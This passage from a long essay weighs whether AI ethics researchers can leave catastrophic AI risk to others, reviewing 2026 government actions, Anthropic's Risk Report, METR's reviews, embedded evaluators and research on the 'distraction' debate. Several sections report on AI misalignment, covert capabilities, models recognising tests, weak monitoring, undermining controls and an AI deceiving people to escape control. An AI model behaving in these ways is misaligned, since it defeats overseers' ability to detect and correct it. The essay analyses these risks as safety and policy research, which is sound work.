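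Even without any such statute, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims licensing. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which findings would lead the government to act again, or whether a risk of losing control of an AI system would be among them.

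The bills in Congress would give this power a firmer basis. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Even if that act passed soon, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Lobbying may keep any of the bills from passing. bradleclerc reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor regulation, while Leading the Future, a political fund that seeks fewer rules and has venture capital backing, aimed to raise $125 million.

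Companies can also stop themselves. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. But Mowshowitz reports criticism that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that leaves the decision for later may well decide responsibly, but other people have less reason to rely on it in advance.

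### What the tests have found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for eight main claims about misalignment in the company's own models, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The report also argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behavior is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's defenses would mitigate catastrophic harm, which means much depends on the earlier claims being right.

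Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company also found a gap in one of its defenses against chemical and biological misuse. A classifier, a program that screens requests to a model, had failed to cover some uses for eleven months before the company noticed.

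In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its assessment of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the July models was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

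METR's verdict is good news for now, but if the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, the verdict doesn't show that safeguards would hold against more capable ones. Each more capable model would then weaken the reassurance unless safeguards improved at least as fast.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not independently inspect the models. They call their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither. The review is a competent second opinion on the company's argument.

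METR had much more access for its next project, on how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Faster research could lead to catastrophe by producing dangerous capabilities before anyone has suitable defenses. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

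Readers can check only part of the newer work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but the public has to trust its judgment on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

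Cotra, who took part in a METR investigation but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the whole field is at an early stage. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests. She adds that no company makes public safety claims that cover all the important questions. On this view, hiring more auditors would not be enough, because they would have no agreed standards to audit against.

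Most of this evidence also comes from a few cooperative companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The leading Chinese developers and xAI did not take part, so the assessment left part of the industry unexamined.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that testing at that stage could not have caught some of the incidents of 2026, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Models can also recognize that they are taking a test, and the danger often depends on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

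In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR access of roughly this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company cannot veto their findings, although it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the program as a way to let outsiders examine information that the company can't safely publish, and refers to a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

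OpenAI's program is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the November pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publicly disclose the limits OpenAI placed on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation.

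*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair, because a team that can investigate only what the company has agreed to in advance may miss a problem that nobody thought to include.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. After the essay appeared, the October agreement removed Anthropic's veto over reports. The essay's main objection still holds, since METR can say publicly that a model is dangerous but can't stop Anthropic from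 using it.

### Neglected compared with what?

Critics who think catastrophic risk gets outsized resources usually compare it with present harms. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, has made a similar complaint. It is now hard to defend the claim that either area gets an outsized share of philanthropic money. The critics have a stronger case on access to AI systems. OpenAI's four partners are examining alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and bias is not on the list. bradleclerc observes that ethics researchers mostly study what AI systems produce because they can't look inside them. Governments have also cut back work on discrimination, as the British institute's new remit and the EEOC's missing guidance show, but this doesn't prove that the money went to catastrophic risk.

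Safety researchers usually compare the effort spent on catastrophic risk with the size of the danger, or with the effort spent on making AI more powerful. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, under human control. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of such a system permanently unless alignment became more robust. If they are right, safety research could have ten times the budget of AI ethics and still be far from ready for superintelligence.

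Both complaints can therefore be true. Catastrophic risk can receive more access and political attention than biased hiring software and still receive much less than it needs. Safety researchers would welcome an increase in safety grants, while critics would object if it came at the expense of work on present harms.

The division-of-labor defense depends partly on whether spending on catastrophic AI risk is adequate for the size of the danger, and people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe will judge that differently. For illustration, imagine that outside funders spend $120 million a year on a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. Someone who puts its probability at 1 percent expects 80 million deaths, so the spending comes to $1.50 per expected death. Someone who puts it at one in a million expects 8,000 deaths, so the same spending comes to $15,000 per expected death.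 The first person will probably think the field is badly neglected and the second that it has plenty of money, even though they agree on how much is spent.

So "others have it covered" may rest on a judgment about probability. A researcher who says it because she has read METR's reviews is relying on other people's work. But if she says it because 1,100 people seem like plenty for such a remote danger, her view is mostly explained by the low probability she assigns to catastrophe, and division of labor is not a separate reason. One could ask her whether she would still consider the coverage adequate if the probability were 10 percent.

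### What a well-informed person can believe now

A researcher in December 2026 can reasonably believe that many competent people work on catastrophic AI risk, and that one more person without the right skills would add little. She can also reasonably believe that the risk from the models METR reviewed was low, since that was METR's best guess and the evidence against it is not strong. The claims that nobody is working on the problem and that no authority can stop a model are both out of date.

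The belief that existing institutions will keep the risk acceptable as models improve is much harder to defend. That would require safeguards that METR's reviewers could not confirm, tests that Cotra says nobody has settled on, and laws that Congress has not passed. Someone could still predict it on the grounds that all three are developing quickly. Someone who thinks AI will never become capable enough to cause a catastrophe doesn't need any of them, but she is relying on a low probability of catastrophe rather than on other people's work.

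Many people presumably formed their view of who was handling the risk in 2023, when Khan said it was not her job. The EU had not yet adopted its AI Act, California had no SB 53, and the British institute was just starting. The view that nobody was in charge was more accurate then than it is now. Those who thought governments were handling the risk were relying on plans. Some of those plans have since become laws and inspections, but the systems they are supposed to control have also become far more capable, so people who still hold either view from 2023 should re-examine it.

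The available reassurance also covers a short period. METR assessed models that existed in July 2026, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A fairness researcher can reasonably rely on such assessments when deciding whether to finish her current project, but they give her very little reason to plan the next thirty years of her career on the assumption that others will keep catastrophic risk under control.

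## When researchers say that attention to catastrophic risk does harm

If a fairness researcher relies on METR to watch for dangerous models but also says that catastrophic risk gets too much attention, she is asking for less of the work she relies on. She may be right, but "this is not my job" can't support that claim, so she needs another reason. She could argue that a catastrophe is too improbable to deserve the attention, that nobody can do anything useful about it yet, that enough people already work on it, or that talking about it has harmful side effects, such as helping AI companies avoid regulation. These are claims about the world that other people can dispute, whatever her job is.

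Researchers who say that attention to catastrophic risk does harm often also say that the risk is improbable. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview with Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. She called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and added that dwelling on it takes the focus away from what is important now. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more generally that doubts about how likely such threats are may make other causes, such as poverty and climate change, relatively more attractive.

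Anyone who relies on this premise has to meet a demanding standard. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity. If a critic put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, that estimate would be ten thousand times the limit. But Price's principle is about when people may set a risk aside, not how much money it should get. The critic could accept it and still think that the present effort is large enough.

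### AlgorithmWatch's reasons

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, the group that investigates automated decisions. They write that it "takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities. Their main targets are longtermism, which they define as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by impartial calculation. Their reasons fall into four groups:

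| Kind of reason | What they claim | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | AlgorithmWatch works on challenges that exist now or soon will | The group's own program |
| Method | Expected-value sums turn guesses about extinction into a trump card | Not setting policy by such sums |
| Morals | Large numbers can't outweigh dignity and basic rights | Limits on what anyone may sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe |
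| Coverage | Longtermist and effective-altruist work gets "outsized resources" | Moving money and attention elsewhere |

The mandate would be enough if they only wanted to explain why AlgorithmWatch develops tools for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights and investigates data centers, discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. But they also call their way of setting priorities "more appropriate" than the longtermist one, which is advice to others about how to set priorities.

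Their objection to method, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, is that estimates of extinction risk are personal judgments, not measurements, and that nearly infinite stakes let even a small estimate outweigh every present concern. This objection is good against longtermist arguments that count all future people, but weaker against the ordinary case for concern, which needs only the people now alive. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) still accepts the longtermist argument but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public. He thinks it is simpler to point out that AI might kill everyone, including the reader's family, within years.

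Loi and colleagues also judge catastrophe to be unlikely. They write of "low-probability extinction events" and "imagined catastrophes", so some of their confidence that attention belongs elsewhere seems to come from a low probability estimate that they never defend.

They make a more original argument that longtermists overlook a danger. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and weakened democracies could fail to cooperate against threats to human survival. Loi and colleagues consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and suspect that it gets less attention because it is harder to model, though they concede that proving such a bias would take empirical research. If they are right, someone who cares only about catastrophe has a reason to fund AlgorithmWatch. But calling the two routes about equally plausible means comparing their probabilities, and Loi and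 colleagues have just argued that nobody can measure one of them.

According to the moral argument, some rights must not be traded away, however large the benefit. That would rule out, for example, putting a whole population under surveillance to slightly reduce the risk of extinction. It doesn't imply that preventing extinction matters less than fair hiring, since an AI that killed everyone would violate everyone's right to life.

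The remaining claim, about resources, most directly supports shifting them. The notes in the web version of the paper cite a 2023 overview of AI safety funding, a look at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025, and press reports. One example is a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is decent evidence of access to power. Loi and colleagues give a funding total for AI safety but none for present harms, so readers can't tell whether AI safety funding is outsized. The Humanity AI foundations announced their plans a month later.

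These researchers also suspect that companies like the subject of catastrophic risk because it doesn't threaten their profits. If superintelligence never arrives, profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. But fear of catastrophe could slow a company down before any catastrophe happens, as it apparently did in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training for safety reasons.

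### Two essays from 2023

The Noema essay by Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, and three co-authors openly gives a low estimate of the risk and defends it. Much of the defense is that AI depends physically on people, who mine the metals, build the chips and run the power plants. An AI that killed them would lose its supplies unless machines already ran the whole economy, and automating the economy to that extent would take long enough to give people many chances to intervene. The rapid progress of AI models since 2023 doesn't refute this argument, which rests on how much physical production is automated rather than on how capable the models are. Häggström replies to arguments of this kind that a rogue AI could deceive people into doing the physical work. Richards and his co-authors had considered that possibility, and recommended training and software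 like those that firms use against phishing. The remaining disagreement is over whether such defenses would work against an AI far more persuasive than a scammer.

Their practical argument is that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and academics can't consider every risk at once. Society spends little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable, and they want it to treat extinction from AI similarly. They don't want research on extinction risk to stop, but they object to making that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, partly because of how this might affect regulation. For example, limits on releasing open models might help against a rogue AI but could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies.

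The essay also claims that prioritizing existential risk may make it harder to deal with known risks, whereas "The converse is not true." Limited time alone can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent working on biased hiring is also an hour not spent on preventing extinction. The claim needs an extra assumption, and the essay offers two. Extinction is so frightening that it may take more than its share of attention, and work on present problems may also lower the risk of extinction.

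*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, relies more on arguments about timing and tractability. They argued that society can reduce present harms now, whereas runaway AI would probably require a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate. They believed most people who signed the 2023 extinction statement privately agreed. In their view, the industry leaders who signed it should have shut down their data centers if they really thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

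That was a fair challenge in May 2023, but the argument from urgency is weaker now. By June 2024, Häggström was reporting that many estimates of how soon AI could rival humanity for control had fallen from decades to less than ten years. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent covers only the next decade. Someone who accepts these timelines can agree with Lazar and his co-authors that urgent problems come first and still rank extinction near the top of the list.

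Their worry about power has held up better. The executives who signed the statement were asking for rules that would cement their own position, like people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters." This can be true even if the danger is real. It is a reason to distrust rules the companies propose and to want someone else to write the rules.

None of the seven writers of these two essays appeals to a mandate or to a division of labor.

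### A fixed pool of attention

The distraction argument is the causal claim that present harms would have received more attention or money if catastrophic risk had received less. Häggström describes two possibilities. If the attention and money available for the dangers of AI are fixed, whatever one field gains, the other loses. But interest in one field might also raise interest in the whole subject, and some of that could benefit the other field.

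Suppose attention to catastrophic risk grows by a, and this makes total attention to the dangers of AI grow by k × a. Attention to present harms then changes by (k − 1) × a. If total attention is fixed, k is 0 and attention to present harms falls by a. If k is 1, it stays the same, and if k is more than 1, it grows.

A hypothetical newspaper runs ten stories a month on the dangers of AI, three about catastrophe and seven about present harms. The catastrophe stories then double to six. If the total stays at ten, the stories about present harms fall to four. If the total rises to 15, they increase to nine, but their share still falls from 70 to 60 percent. In that second case, a critic could correctly complain that present harms get a smaller share of the coverage, and an opponent could correctly reply that there are more stories about present harms than before.

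The value of k probably differs between institutions. A newspaper can make room by dropping stories about other subjects, such as house prices, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days, and a foundation may have fixed its AI budget a year in advance. So the distraction argument could be true of a committee even if it is false of the press.

Even if the total amount of attention is fixed, moving some of it from biased hiring to catastrophic risk does harm only if it was doing more good before. Häggström therefore thinks it matters more whether the risk is real. A serious risk would justify taking some time from other problems, whereas any time spent on an imaginary one is wasted.

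Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from articles in the popular media. In their version, talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

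On investment, they accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. On executives, they note that rich industries have long dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing against a system that escapes control.

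Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not neutral. Its political evidence is also out of date. Swoboda and colleagues cite the California governor's decision to sign bills on deepfakes and veto one on catastrophic risk, but California has since adopted SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, but his successor withdrew it.

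Critics use the same order as evidence for the opposite view. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* acknowledges that the order mentioned civil rights and labor, but objects that its strongest requirements were for large, highly capable models. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an order can cover many topics and impose strict requirements on only some of them. Those requirements matter more than the topics covered to someone who has lost a job to a biased algorithm.

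### What the experiments measured

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate risks such as bias, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

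The extinction headlines had some effect. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If attention were a fixed pool in people's heads, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes in how people who read about extinction rated immediate harms, compared with the control group:

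| What people rated | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
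| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will be low by chance.

Only one of the seven changes is negative. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study's results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

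*More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI* summarizes a much smaller survey that had a similar result. Friedrich asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those who answered the safety questions first showed somewhat more support for policies against bias, and no less concern about bias on any measure.

Some readers have overstated these findings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* reads Hoes and Gilardi as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise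 and regulators' attention.

The public may not pay much attention to catastrophic risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage of AI risks leans toward tangible effects on society. If the news mostly covers these effects, it is hard to see how extinction could be crowding out present harms there.

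### Budgets and hearing days

A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten, but a committee chair with twelve hearing days has to take a day from one subject to give it to another. The experiments also measured ordinary people's reactions to a few headlines, while a handful of officials and foundation staff set budgets, often after months of lobbying. A ministry could therefore move its only AI team from bias to another subject even if public concern about bias held steady.

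Critics usually have these decisions in mind. In a statement to US senators, Okezue Bell warned that effective altruists' focus on long-term risk "diverts support away from groups addressing algorithmic injustice." A survey of the public can't show whether that is true.

In 2023, Erich Grunewald examined whether attention to catastrophic risk had harmed AI ethics by looking at what had happened since that spring, when the pause letter and the extinction statement put the issue in the headlines. His indicators included new policies, web searches, the social media followings of prominent AI ethics researchers, and grants to their organizations. Most held steady or rose, with the possible exception of searches about copyright. Häggström reads the results as pointing "quite clearly" to a substantial net gain for AI ethics during the rest of that year, but warns that confounders rule out strong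 conclusions about the cause.

The main confounder is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just made everyone more interested in AI. Groups that study bias might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a chart of their growth can't rule that out. Grants are also slow, so foundations may have decided on some 2023 awards before the headlines appeared. Grunewald's figures are evidence against a collapse in support for AI ethics in 2023, but they are too old to show anything about budgets in 2026.

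Later events don't follow a single pattern. The first international AI summit, in Britain in 2023, concentrated on severe risks. The agenda of the Paris summit in February 2025 included public interest AI, the future of work and trust. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane called this progress "in the right direction," although she thought it neglected corporate and military power. That same month the British government told its AI institute to drop bias and concentrate on security. This is the clearest case of one institution giving up work on present harms to focus on severe risks. But the government ruled out work on freedom of speech in the same sentence, which suggests that politics influenced the decision as much as any fear of catastrophe did.

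The EEOC retreated from algorithmic discrimination after a change of president, and there is no sign that the agency moved anyone to work on extinction. This suggests that not every setback for work on present harms should be blamed on attention to catastrophic risk. The distraction argument still lacks support. Better evidence would come from comparing a funder or committee that took up catastrophic risk at a known date with similar bodies that didn't, to see whether its spending on present harms then fell behind theirs.

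### Who asks whom to step back

Häggström expected to find AI ethics and AI safety researchers accusing each other of taking all the attention, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He writes that the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about AI ethics work, only about that field's insistence that they stop talking about their own. He says his sympathies lie mainly with AI safety, and he relied on reading and conversation, not a count. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways the two fields deal with their differences, only one of which is open hostility.

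An obvious reply is that the less powerful group has more reason to complain, since a field that already has money and ministers' attention doesn't need to ask anyone to step back. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, says that researchers who warned about algorithmic harms struggled for attention and funding. It adds that some lost their jobs over it, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment, and then watched people in the alignment community gloat about their press coverage.

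Safety researchers have been dismissive too. The same paper mentions their worry that working only on algorithmic harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, which comes close to calling that work pointless. It also quotes a complaint from their side that people who raised the alarm faced mockery and worse job prospects.

The reply explains why people in AI ethics complain more, but it doesn't show that AI safety took anything from them. If they complain because their field is in a weak position, the complaints should fade as Humanity AI's money arrives, and safety researchers should start to complain wherever their own position weakens.

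Different beliefs could produce the same asymmetry even if both fields had equal funding and treated each other politely. Nearly everyone in AI safety accepts that biased software exists and hurts people. Geoffrey Hinton, in a remark that Häggström quotes, ranks the replacement of humanity as the more serious threat but says that people urgently need to confront bias. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of AI companies, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", and someone who believes that has no reason to want more work on it.

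For this reason, a researcher's call for others to stop attending to catastrophic risk is better evidence that she has a low credence in catastrophe than her own choice of work is. Suppose an observer thinks she is equally likely to have a low or a high credence, and that 40 percent of comparable people with a low credence make the distraction argument, compared with 10 percent of those with a high one. If she makes the argument, the observer should raise the probability that her credence is low from 50 to 80 percent. These percentages are invented, but the gap between them is plausible, because a person who just has a different job has no motive to make the argument.

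Someone who thinks catastrophe quite likely could still want the danger to get less publicity. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against doomsday talk, as Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, claims that such talk drives countries to race each other to build AI, and she might fear that a race would make catastrophe more likely. To identify her, one could ask whether she would also cut the safety research that never makes the news.

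## What publications and surveys show about work and belief

Asking one researcher for her reasons can show whether the division-of-labor defense applies to her, but not how many others it applies to. Bibliometric studies, which sort and count publications, show what large numbers of researchers work on and with whom. Surveys show what researchers say they believe, though hardly any have asked people in AI ethics about catastrophe.

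### What the papers mention

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings since 2018 of the field's two main conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 labs and individual researchers.

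A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and "integration" is how far it brings the two fields' concepts or problems together. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high. Leaving out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't get, the results were:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
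|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4 percent of the papers do not engage with the other field. The engagement scores can't show whether an author deliberately refused to engage, which is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement. A paper on error rates in tenant-screening software gets the lowest score if it discusses only that subject. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40 percent of the safety papers do mention the other field, mostly in passing.

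The 72 papers are not a count of people who make the division-of-labor defense in print. Compartmentalized coexistence resembles that defense because it includes collaborations in which one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment, without working out how the two interact. But a paper must argue that the two fields' concerns are connected to get a high integration score. A fairness paper with one sentence leaving loss of control to safety researchers would probably score low on both scales and count as disengaged.

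The confrontational papers provide more evidence about belief. Some argue that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others make the distraction argument. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits Häggström's impression that ethics researchers ask safety researchers to step back more often than the reverse. But only 26 ethics papers are confrontational, so open hostility is rare at these conferences, even if it is common on social media.

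A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded the stance that the 163 papers outside the disengaged group took toward particular risks and remedies. Of its 1,254 judgments, 71 percent recorded endorsement, 26 percent recorded endorsement with conditions, and only 1.4 percent, about 17, recorded a paper disputing a risk or remedy. This suggests that even writers who engage with the other field seldom say in print that a danger is overstated. However, nobody compared the model's judgments with independent human ones.

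Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the engagement and integration scores by scoring 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the first model had initially put in one of the three small categories, and 100 random papers from the rest. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures partly reflect how convincing the model's reasons were.

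The check on disengaged papers was also small, covering only 100. Even if the model classified all of them correctly, it could plausibly have misclassified up to 3 percent of the others. That would be about 100 papers, which is a lot compared with the 163 in the small categories. Well over 90 percent of papers would still be disengaged, but the differences between the small categories are less certain than they look when reported to decimal places.

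### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship shows a similar divide. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant results, leaving 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of the collaborations in these papers, 83.1 percent were between people in the same group, either safety or ethics. If specialists had chosen their co-authors at random, about half would have been.

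The same data also show a lot of overlap. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51 percent had worked in both fields, judging by the keywords in their papers, while 22 percent had published only on ethics and 27 percent only on safety. It isn't clear how the calculation of the 83.1 percent figure treated the mixed authors. The figure fits the separate rates for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) exactly if the calculation left them out or assigned each of them to one field. If it left them out, the figure covers only collaborations among specialists, who make up slightly less than half of the 4,564 authors.

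However, the overlap may be less impressive than it looks, because the definition of safety is broad. The 114 safety keywords include "existential risk" and "loss of control", but also "AI robustness", "interpretability", "testing" and "validation". A researcher could publish one paper on gender bias in machine translation and another on why a medical image classifier fails with a new brand of scanner. She would then count as having worked in both fields without having written about catastrophe. The language model might not have removed the second paper, since its instructions also defined safety to include robustness and interpretability.

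Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, but most of the concentration they found is typical of a co-author network with a few very prolific members. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups, and the figure was still 86.4 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

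An ethics researcher who says that others are handling catastrophic risk should have some way of knowing this, such as by working with them. The network suggests that many specialists lack that contact, but it can't show whether they have read the relevant work or asked a friend about it.

### How to read silence

A paper on biased hiring software does not mention AI catastrophe because it is about hiring. The researcher who wrote it might give catastrophe a 10 percent chance and leave it to people with the right training, might consider it a fantasy, or might never have thought about it. The omission is equally consistent with a division of labor, a belief that catastrophe is unlikely, and indifference.

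Most of the safety papers never mention AI ethics, although nearly everyone in AI safety accepts that biased software hurts people. Leaving a topic out of a paper is therefore weak evidence of what researchers believe about it.

Silence in publications is equally poor evidence for the division-of-labor defense. Based on publications alone, it could describe nearly everyone in AI ethics or almost nobody.

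### What AI researchers in general say

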